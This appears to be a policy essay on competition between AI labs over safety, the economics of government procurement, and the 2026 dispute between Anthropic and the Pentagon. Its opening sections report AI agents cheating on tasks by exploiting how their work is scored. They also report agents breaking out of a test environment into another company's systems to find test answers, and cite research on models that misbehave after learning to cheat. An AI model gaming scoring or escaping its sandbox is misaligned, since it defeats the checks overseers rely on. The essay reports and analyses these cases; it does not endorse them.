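If competition forced every lab to the same level of caution, their models would behave about equally badly. They don't. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in early December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by exploiting a flaw in how their work is scored. The startup ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. These are some of the results:

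| Model | Lab | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The range is very wide for companies that hire from the same pool of researchers and sell to many of the same customers. Some of the variation has little to do with a lab's attitude, since Google's models alone run from 8 to 63 percent. The Pentagon's 2025 awards came well before these models, but they can't have rewarded a difference in conduct, since all four labs in the table got the same terms.

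Customers also want a low cheating rate, because an agent that tampers with a test hasn't fixed the software. The ranking may therefore reflect how well labs serve customers more than how much they spend on preventing disasters, though the two overlap somewhat. InternetUA reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. It also cited Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

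Published rankings can strengthen safety competition by letting buyers compare labs. The business technology press covered Gray Swan's tracker within a week, for example in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). If buyers take notice, the lowest-ranked labs have a commercial reason to improve, at least on the behavior that Gray Swan measures.

Labs have said openly that their caution about the most serious risks depends on their rivals. OpenAI wrote into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it replaced this with a promise that depends partly on whether it is leading the field.

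Such exceptions are understandable, since a lab that stops alone may lose its position without making the world much safer. But they also mean that one careless lab can lower the standards of the rest. A government that buys from that lab or promotes it abroad makes the others more likely to use their exceptions. A rule that holds every lab to the same safeguards would make them less likely to do so.

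People in a laboratory game behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. They reacted to the opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. Players in a game don't have boards, engineers or lawyers to stop them, so the result is better evidence of the temptation to neglect safety than of what a lab would do.

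Anthropic's recent conduct doesn't fit the race models well. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. On November 30, Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

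At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $7.7 billion in six weeks. If the delay cost it even 3 percent of that, about $230 million, the loss would exceed the ceiling of its Pentagon award. As far as anyone knows, customers didn't ask for the delay, and OpenAI was close behind. A purely profit-seeking lab in that position ought to have sped up. Perhaps Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about the danger, or expect caution to help them later with regulators, staff and customers.

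The delay is short, however, and smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. That supports Gan's view that one lab's restraint achieves little unless the others are bound to do the same. For a patron who wants caution, the useful lesson is that a leading lab with plenty of cash was willing to accept the delay.

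Money problems seem to make companies less safe. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, the economist Nancy Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that those with lower profit margins tended to have more accidents, especially the smaller ones. Safety work is easy to postpone when cash is short, because skipping an inspection saves money today and usually nothing happens. But bad management could cause both losses and crashes, so the link doesn't prove that more money would have prevented the accidents.

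Anthropic has raised so much money that it is under no pressure to cut spending. Financial strain is a more serious worry for a startup that might run out of chips, or for a lab whose investors have begun to doubt it. Steady government orders could relieve that strain and leave money for safety work, although a firm that expects the state to rescue it may take more risks.

### One project or several?

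If racing is the problem, a government could try to end it by merging work on the most powerful models into one project. In Gan's model, a single lab would develop at the same pace as three labs under a common rule, because it has no rivals and bears all the danger it creates.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a joint project run by the United States and its allies with private companies. It would begin with a pilot and gradually absorb the remaining projects. Belfield argues that it could be safer, more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than projects led by big technology companies or single states. The strongest argument is probably security. When Belfield wrote, no AI company met the third of the research organization RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably keep out criminal gangs. A few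 government-grade sites are easier to guard than the networks of several competing companies.

However, having rivals makes it easier to judge how safe a lab is. Gemini 4 Neon's cheating rate of 8 percent looks poor because GPT-6.2 Astra's is below 1 percent. If Google's were the only project, officials might conclude that 8 percent was the best anyone could do. A safety researcher who loses an argument at one lab can also take the idea to another. And merging the labs would leave the government with only one supplier. The Pentagon has faced a milder version of this problem since its contractors merged in the 1990s.

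A single project would have to build substitutes for these checks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether to merge the labs, but lists what a government-run project would need. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to block new training runs. One team would estimate the size of the risks and a separate team would manage them. Staff could raise objections anonymously through a process that required them to be resolved. But all of these bodies would belong to the same project and answer to a government that wanted it to succeed.

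That government might also want it to hurry. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race for AI that matches humans in all areas. Such a project would end the race between American labs but intensify the one with China. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the risk of disaster only slightly. If every team's capability is public, five teams at half hostility have a 45 percent chance of disaster in the table above, and two teams at full hostility have a 42 percent chance.

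The main benefit in Gan's model comes from a binding limit on how much computing power each lab puts into making models more capable, and such a limit doesn't require a merger. A government could keep three separate labs, and go on comparing them, if it could check that all three were obeying the limit.

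## What does a powerful government buyer do to safety it cannot write into a contract?

A government that only buys from labs also has trouble checking on them. Its contract can specify how quickly a model must answer and how many officials can use it at once, but largely can't specify how hard the lab must look for dangerous behavior before a release. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models what a profit-seeking contractor does with that freedom. Its main example is private prisons, but the model applies to any service whose quality can't be fully written into a contract.

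### Cutting costs within the contract

A government pays a contractor a fixed price for a service. The contractor can put effort, e, into finding cuts that save c(e) but lower the quality of the service by an amount worth b(e) to the government. Both sides can see the drop in quality, but neither could prove it in court, and the contract is too vague for the cuts to breach it. So the contractor keeps c(e), pays for the effort and ignores b(e).

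Suppose that a contractor's cost-cutting effort e saves c(e) = 4√e and lowers quality by b(e) = 2√e, both in millions of dollars, and that each unit of effort costs $1 million. The contractor maximizes 4√e − e, so it adds effort until the marginal saving, 2/√e, equals the marginal cost of 1, which happens at e = 4. The best level for society also accounts for the lost quality, so it maximizes 4√e − 2√e − e, which gives e = 1.

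| Effort | Savings | Lost quality | Contractor's gain | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | $4 million | $2 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| e = 4 | $8 million | $4 million | $4 million | $0 |

The contractor's extra cuts earn it another $1 million and erase society's entire gain. (Hart and colleagues assume that each further cut does at least as much damage as the one before. That isn't true in this example, but both solutions still hold.) Society's best choice still includes some cost-cutting. For example, a lab that automates a tedious test may save a lot of staff time and lose very little.

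A lab can cut costs too far in many ways. It can test a new model for two weeks instead of six, reuse the tests it wrote for the last version, or screen inputs and outputs with a smaller, cheaper program that misses more. A lab that does any of these can still give the ministry the safety evaluation its contract requires before delivery.

Prison contracts show how this happens even when officials try to prevent it. In June 1995, a riot broke out at a New Jersey detention center that ESMOR ran for the US immigration service. ESMOR had won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract specified the types of workers to hire, but ESMOR found it could comply by hiring former warehouse guards. When the riot started, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR had also plainly violated the contract's training requirements, and the immigration service had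 not done what it could to enforce them.

Well-drafted prison contracts borrow standards from the American Correctional Association, which mostly require a prison to have a written policy on a subject without specifying what the policy must contain. A contract that requires a lab to have a safety framework would have the same weakness, but it would at least give officials grounds to complain if the lab ignored its framework.

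Hart and colleagues had little evidence on whether private prisons are worse overall. Evaluators in Tennessee rated one private and two public prisons highly, although the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months and the public ones reported 21 and 51. The prisons may have recorded injuries differently. Their model explains why a contractor would be tempted to cut quality, but it doesn't predict how far a particular contractor will go.

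### Improvements that the supplier has to share

The contractor can also put effort, i, into improving the service. To charge more for an improvement the government didn't order, it has to negotiate a new price with the government, the only customer in the model. Hart and colleagues assume that the two split the gain equally.

Suppose an investment of i million dollars produces an improvement worth 4√i million dollars. The best investment for society is $4 million, which produces an improvement worth $8 million. The contractor keeps only half the value, 2√i million dollars, so it invests $1 million and produces an improvement worth $4 million. Tsoy's lab collects too little safety data for the same reason, since it shares the value of that data with its subscribers.

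A lab's engineers might think of a better way to catch an AI agent that exceeds its instructions on a classified network. If the ministry will pay half of what the idea is worth, the lab will develop only the cheapest part of it. The lab therefore does too much work that lowers safety and too little that raises it.

A government could avoid the first problem by running the service itself, as Sitaraman and Pascal propose for some AI. Public employees need permission to change how the service works, so they can't profit from a saving while ignoring the damage. But they get at most half of the net gain from their ideas, and less if the government could use the ideas without them. With the same numbers as before, the results are:

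| Who runs the service | Effort on savings | Effort on improvements | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible choice | 1 | 4 | $5 million |
| Private contractor | 4 | 1 | $3 million |
| Employee the government can't replace | 0.25 | 1 | $3.75 million |
| Employee whose ideas are worth half as much after a replacement | 0.06 | 0.25 | $2.19 million |

In this example, public provision is better only if the employees are hard to replace. Hart and colleagues favor it where cost cuts do great damage and new ideas matter little, as in maximum security prisons. In AI, cost cuts also do great damage, but new ideas matter enormously, so the model doesn't settle the question. Their analysis of schools was similarly inconclusive until they considered that parents could choose between schools.

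Frontier labs also have private customers, who can buy elsewhere. A lab that makes its model less reliable to save money on a government contract may lose far more in private sales. Hart and colleagues show that a private supplier has exactly the right incentives if buyers can judge quality and suppliers compete at every level of quality. The problems in their economic model are therefore most serious for frontier labs in work that only governments buy, such as models for classified networks, and in protection against rare disasters, which private customers can't judge either.

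### When the buyer measures speed and capability

A lab has a limited number of good engineers, so rewarding one kind of work can draw them away from another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

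Suppose a ministry can measure a lab's work on making its model faster and more capable, but not its safety work. If we leave out the lab's dislike of financial risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward per unit of measured work is B₁ − B₂ × d. B₁ is what that unit is worth to the ministry, B₂ is what a unit of safety work is worth to it, and d is the amount of safety work that each unit of measured work displaces.

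Suppose a unit of capability is worth 10 and a unit of safety is worth 8. If each unit of capability work displaces half a unit of safety work, the ministry should pay 6 per unit of capability. If capability work instead makes safety work easier, so that each unit adds a quarter unit of safety work, the ministry should pay 12. Both cases occur in AI. Training a model to follow instructions helps with both capability and safety, while a month of extra testing delays the product.

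In the extreme case, the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, and the supplier can move its time freely between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the buyer should then pay a fixed fee and offer no reward for results, because any bonus for the measured task would draw all the supplier's time to it. They assume that people will do some work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it. The result may explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays make them miserable. Commercial clients can specify and monitor quality better, and their contracts often include penalties or bonuses for timing.

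A ministry that pays labs for benchmark scores and fast delivery should therefore expect less effort on safety, even if nobody there wants that. A flat fee would help less with a frontier lab than with a builder, because the lab's private customers, who pay much more than the government does, would still be paying for speed and capability.

Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two alternatives to adjusting the reward. The buyer can restrict what the supplier does with its time, which makes most sense when performance is hard to measure. It can also give the easily measured tasks to one supplier and the rest to another. A ministry could pay one company to build an AI system and another to test it for faults, so the testers would not risk losing a delivery bonus by reporting problems.

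### What changes when one buyer dominates

Monopsony power affects both how much a supplier improves its product and in what direction. In the example above, the contractor kept half the value of an improvement. If a dominant buyer left it with only a quarter, the contractor would choose i = 0.25 and deliver an improvement worth $2 million, when the best choice would have produced one worth $8 million. A buyer that bargains hard can get a low price but fewer of the safety improvements it did not think to order.

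A lab with thousands of customers has to design for varied tastes and would be foolish to make its product worse for most customers to please one, but a supplier with a single customer studies how that customer chooses. If a procurement office awards points for speed and says little about testing, the supplier's sales team will tell its engineers that speed counts for more.

The Pentagon accounts for a small share of the largest labs' revenue, so it has this kind of power mainly over specialized products. It could still influence the rest of a lab's business if the lab sells everyone the same model, or if engineers reuse what they built for the military. Whether that makes other customers safer depends on what the military asked for.

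### What a demanding buyer can pay for

Some protection costs more than private customers will pay, and a government may be the only buyer willing to make up the difference. Suppose it would cost a lab $300 million to protect its model weights against foreign intelligence services, and private customers would pay only $100 million more for a model with that protection. The lab won't add it unless another buyer, such as a defense ministry offering $250 million, covers the rest. If the lab protects every copy of the weights the same way, everyone else benefits too.

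The ministry can also check some of this work, for example by hiring people to try to steal the weights. Failed attempts are better evidence of security than a written policy, though they aren't proof. Hart and colleagues thought private companies were well suited to supplying weapons for similar reasons. A government can require a weapon to meet well-specified performance standards, which limits the damage from cost-cutting, and it badly wants better designs.

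Government contracts can also lead companies to spend more of their own money on research. Belenzon and Cioaca (2021), in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, matched $5.9 trillion of US government contracts to 4,520 publicly traded firms between 1980 and 2015. Firms with promising technology may win research contracts because they are already growing, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect. To avoid this, they predicted each firm's contracts from changes outside its control, such as unexpected gains in an agency's budget. They also studied the effects of the shift in government purchases caused by the end of the Cold War.

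The 2023 revision of the paper estimated that an extra $10 million in R&D contracts led a firm to spend $4.7 million more of its own money on R&D. The firm's scientists also published 3 percent more papers, and it employed 10 percent more renowned scientists. The revision found no effect on patents.

Belenzon and Cioaca think firms spend this money because a successful research contract often leads to a production contract awarded without competition. The firms in their data received an average of $93 million a year in production and other later-stage contracts, and $18 million for research. In 2021, the rocket company Blue Origin offered to cover up to $2 billion of NASA's costs to stay in the competition to build a moon lander. Decades earlier, Texas Instruments developed the integrated circuit in the hope of winning a contract for missile guidance components.

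This is encouraging for alignment research, because the effect appeared in science that firms struggle to profit from themselves. It held for papers that rivals' patents cited and for papers that the firm's own patents did not cite. The promise of a large order could make it worthwhile for a lab to develop a way to detect deception in a model, even if rivals benefit too.

But firms invest in whatever will win them the promised order. If officials choose the lab with the most capable model, the promise will draw more private money into capability. The government also has to give up some later competition to make the promise credible. The published version of *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2025) reported that the effect of such promises was concentrated in large firms that do both research and production, and had weakened as the government separated research contracts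 from production contracts. Frontier labs do both, so they are the kind of firm that would respond.

A government contract can also change what a company sells to everyone else. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) identified 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition software, of which 1,095 had won at least one government contract. Police contracts gave companies access to video from street cameras, and some cities had many more cameras than others.

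The three economists compared firms before and after their first police contract, and contracts in places with many cameras per person with contracts in places with few. After three years, the firms with access to more data had released 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20 percent over their earlier output. They had also released 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 52 percent. The two groups had followed similar trends before the contracts, which makes it more likely that the data caused the difference.

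These companies could reuse the police data, or the software they had trained on it, in products for shops. An AI lab could similarly reuse a defense against sabotage it had built for an army. But Beraja and colleagues counted products and didn't measure their safety. A company can reuse a method of tracking people as easily as a method of protecting them, so the spillover makes what the first customer wanted more important.

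### Contests and bidders

A government might not know which protections to ask for. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied a US Air Force program that gives small companies research funding. In its conventional contests, the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also held open contests, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

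Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the program funded those above a cutoff. Companies just above and just below a cutoff are probably much alike, so Howell and colleagues estimated the effect of winning by comparing them. Their main sample had 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program. They note that the military is an unusual customer because it is the only buyer in its market, may tolerate a lot of risk, and can buy on a huge scale if a project succeeds.

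Winning an open contest raised a company's chance of later getting a regular defense contract by 11.4 percentage points, of attracting venture capital by 12 points, and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a conventional contest improved none of these chances and only made the company more likely to win further awards from the same program. The Air Force considered this a failure because it wanted new suppliers.

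Open contests could help with AI safety, since a lab's engineers may know of dangers that officials have never heard of and so would leave out of a detailed specification. But the Air Force's open contests worked partly because companies could adapt technology they were already developing for private customers. Howell and colleagues found larger relative effects among firms outside the defense sector. A company has much less reason to propose a safeguard that neither its private customers nor the Air Force would buy.

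Inviting more bidders can lower quality if the buyer chooses by price. US defense agencies must use a public website to advertise contracts they expect to exceed $25,000. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, used that threshold to study awards between $10,000 and $40,000. Advertising brought in about 60 percent more bids and lowered prices by 6 percent, but it also made cost overruns 7 percent and delays 8 percent more likely.

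The trouble arose mainly because different companies won, and much less because the same companies behaved worse under pressure. It was greatest for services and complex purchases. A buyer that invites only suppliers it knows can exclude those it expects to do badly, but it can also exclude competitors to help a friend. Carril and colleagues calculated that advertising nearly all simple purchases and few complex ones would save about $104 million a year.

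None of these contracts was for a major weapons system or a frontier model, and the evidence covers overruns rather than accidents. Still, an AI agent for intelligence work is closer to a complex service than to a simple product like printer paper. Price can hardly decide between a lab that charges civilian agencies $1 and one that charges 42 cents, so with AI the danger is more likely to come from labs competing on speed or on how few requests their models refuse. Spreading orders across several labs, as the Pentagon has done, gives it more alternatives if one performs badly, but this helps with safety only if officials can tell which lab that is.

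### Whose safety does a ministry want?

Hart and colleagues assume that the official who signs the contract wants what is best for society. In their model, the contractor cuts quality because the official can't enforce the contract. With AI, the official may also not want some kinds of safety at all, because an accident that harms a ministry affects its budget very differently from one in which the ministry harms somebody else.

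| Kind of safety | Who suffers if it fails | What the ministry probably wants |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers and reliable agents | Its own staff and operations | As much as it can afford |
| Protection of classified data | The ministry and its sources | Very strict protection |
| Protection of model weights from theft | The state, and anyone the thief attacks | Strong protection, especially in defense |
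| Agents that don't deceive their supervisors | The ministry first, then others | Yes, but it may not notice the problem |
| Refusal to help users make weapons | The public | Yes for other users, often no for its own staff |
| Limits on surveillance | The people under surveillance | Fewer limits, if surveillance is its job |
| Delay until a lab understands a new model | Potentially everyone, including foreigners | Usually the model sooner |

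Demand from defense ministries is therefore good for security and reliability. A general who gets invented coordinates from an AI system has good reason to complain, and will probably do so more forcefully than a commercial customer would. Protecting model weights is the best example, because the ministry wants it for its own reasons and the public benefits too.

Procurement officials don't have the same reason to complain about harm to outsiders as about harm to the ministry. Suppose that in the earlier example only a quarter of the lost quality hurts the ministry and the rest hurts other people, and that the ministry can write a perfect contract, so the lab has to take the ministry's losses into account. Together they would choose the effort that maximizes 4√e − 0.5√e − e, which is about 3.1. That is slightly better than the contractor's own choice of 4, but still far above the level of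 1 that is best for society. Better contract terms won't fix this unless they account for the outsiders' interests.

Facial recognition is a clear case. A related paper, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues), found that Chinese local governments bought more of the technology after local unrest. A police force in that position wants software that correctly identifies protesters. Greater accuracy protects some bystanders from mistaken arrest, but it makes the software more dangerous to the protesters. *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman), the 2021 version of the study of police data, also warned that demand from surveillance states may infringe on civil liberties, even as it promotes growth.

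Other parts of a government may care more about outsiders. A health ministry would have to deal with an engineered epidemic, so it has a strong interest in models that refuse to help make pathogens. But it may have no say in the army's contracts. Elected leaders can make the army consider the wider public, but they have little reason to make it consider people in other countries.

A catastrophe can harm the ministry as well as everyone else, since officials can die in an engineered epidemic too. But the ministry bears only a small part of the harm and gets most of the benefit of having a new AI model early, much like the racing labs in Gan's model. If it finds a safeguard inconvenient and is an important enough customer, it can insist on a contract term allowing any lawful use.

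## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

From the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon insisted on such a term, and Anthropic refused it. Both sides later had to file their emails and memos in court, so outsiders can follow the dispute almost day by day. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of the company's two lawsuits, gives the fullest account.

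### From contract to ban

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after vetting it for eighteen months, and from March 2025 the military used a separate version of the model, Claude Gov. The $200 million award followed in July.

Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could identify a target and fire without a person deciding. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit on Claude Gov and couldn't see what the military asked the model to do, so it depended on the Pentagon to keep its word.

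The dispute began when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, Dario Amodei explained that Claude couldn't yet handle autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also said that AI made forms of surveillance possible that lawmakers had not considered when they wrote the existing rules.

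The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The argument was therefore mostly about who would decide how Claude could be used. Secretary Pete Hegseth set the whole department's position on January 9, 2026, with a memo requiring "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

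Two incidents made officials more suspicious. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role" in operations. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

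Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or force it to provide Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what the country needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to the military and the second that it is indispensable.

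Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but that the Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was ordering the designation and that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic.

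Civilian agencies obeyed within days. The Treasury, the State Department, the government's personnel office and the housing finance regulator cut Anthropic off, and the agency in charge of nuclear weapons sent it stop-work orders. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Michael explained the reasoning in a four-page memo. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

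### What the designation forbids

Read literally, Hegseth's post would have stopped Amazon and Google from renting computers to Anthropic, because both sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Government lawyers later conceded that no law allowed him to order this.

The two formal designations are narrower and rest on different laws. One uses section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces, which Congress wrote in 2010 to protect sensitive military computer systems. That designation bars Anthropic from supplying those systems as a contractor or subcontractor. The Justice Department told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for their other customers. They could even use it to write software for a national security system, as long as Anthropic wasn't formally a subcontractor on the job, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply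 Chain Risk “Designation”*.

The other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is the one still in force. The act lets the department refuse to buy from a supplier and forbid subcontracts that use the supplier for the department's work. MeriTalk reported that the designation stops contractors from using Claude on defense contracts. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told it to write the ban into current and future contracts.

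A company that makes both fighter jets and airliners can therefore still use Claude for its airliner work. But it would have to keep that work separate from its fighter jet work and prove to the Pentagon that it has done so, which helps explain why Anthropic feared losing such customers altogether.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26, but on April 8 the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict.

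Lin gave her final ruling on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied the company a hearing before punishing it. By then the government had retreated from its main technical argument, the warning in Michael's memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a battle. Evidence the government did not rebut showed that the company cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that only a lack of "trust" set Anthropic apart, and that the Pentagon's main reason for the distrust was what the company had said in the press.

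Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. The intelligence under secretary should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it himself while negotiating the contract. Nobody seemed to have considered any milder measure. But Lin wrote that the Pentagon was still free to choose its AI vendor, and her order let it end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

Four weeks later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 law covers. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and such restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when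 needed.

The two laws define a supply-chain risk in similar but not identical words, and much of the disagreement comes from the differences:

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from 2010 | Section 4713, from the 2018 act |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
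| Does an open restriction count? | No, the law is about covert acts | Yes, whatever the motive |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Should it have tried something milder? | Yes, and it didn't consider doing so | No, it could make a "clean break" |
| When did Anthropic deserve a hearing? | Before the decision | Afterward was soon enough |
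| Result | Designation and both orders unlawful | Designation stands |

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. The two courts disagreed about motive, though they looked at the same few weeks. Lin relied on the insults in the announcements and their timing, a day after Amodei's public refusal. She noted that the limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a risk. The appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but thought the company's refusal to sign explained the exclusion.

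Anthropic had also told the appeals court that it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. The majority replied that the company shapes the model's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't be expected to keep using old versions. This reasoning extends beyond contract terms, because if training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulating it, the refusals that every frontier lab builds into its models could count too. The court didn't have to decide how far this reasoning extends, because it also relied on the dispute over the military operation.

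Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only deceptive, hostile acts. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions from the start. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same treatment. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, similarly argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that a law against foreign espionage had become a possible means of coercing ordinary suppliers.

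On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The full court has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear this case too. For now, Anthropic has beaten one designation but remains subject to the other.

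### What the other labs signed

OpenAI announced its agreement on classified networks within hours of the ban. The contract language it published allows all lawful purposes but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That clause relies on existing rules rather than setting a new one, though OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules as they stood at signing.

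OpenAI also described safeguards that don't depend on the contract's wording. Its models run only in the cloud, so nobody can install them inside a weapon. It decides how to train them and which filters to run, and some of its employees with security clearances stay involved. After criticism from OpenAI's users and staff, the company and the Pentagon added a sentence within days that forbids intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers.

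OpenAI said that this gave it more protection than a usage policy alone. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater," though he later apologized for the memo's tone. Both had a point, since Anthropic's limits were clearer on paper but OpenAI may be better placed to notice a violation. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the military was keeping to its limits, and OpenAI agreed to broader terms. Outsiders can't check how either arrangement works on a classified network.

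A few days before the ban, Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to allow all lawful uses on classified systems, according to press reports, and no comparable safeguards have become public. In April, Google reportedly signed a contract allowing any lawful government purpose. The contract states that the models aren't intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it reportedly gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with companies including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI's parent, SpaceX.

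Officials also tried to extend the principle to civilian agencies. In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a standard clause for AI contracts that would let agencies use a model for any lawful government purpose. Under the draft, a model could not refuse a request because of its vendor's discretionary policies. Contractors objected. Such a clause would reach much further than the Pentagon dispute, since it could apply to a model that an agriculture department uses to draft letters. It would also make it harder for a lab to avoid these terms by leaving military work to its rivals.

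### Did refusing cost Anthropic business?

The refusal may have hurt Anthropic, but it didn't cripple the company. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had more than tripled since the start of the year when it went public on November 19. Although the appeals court had already upheld the label, the first closing price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported.

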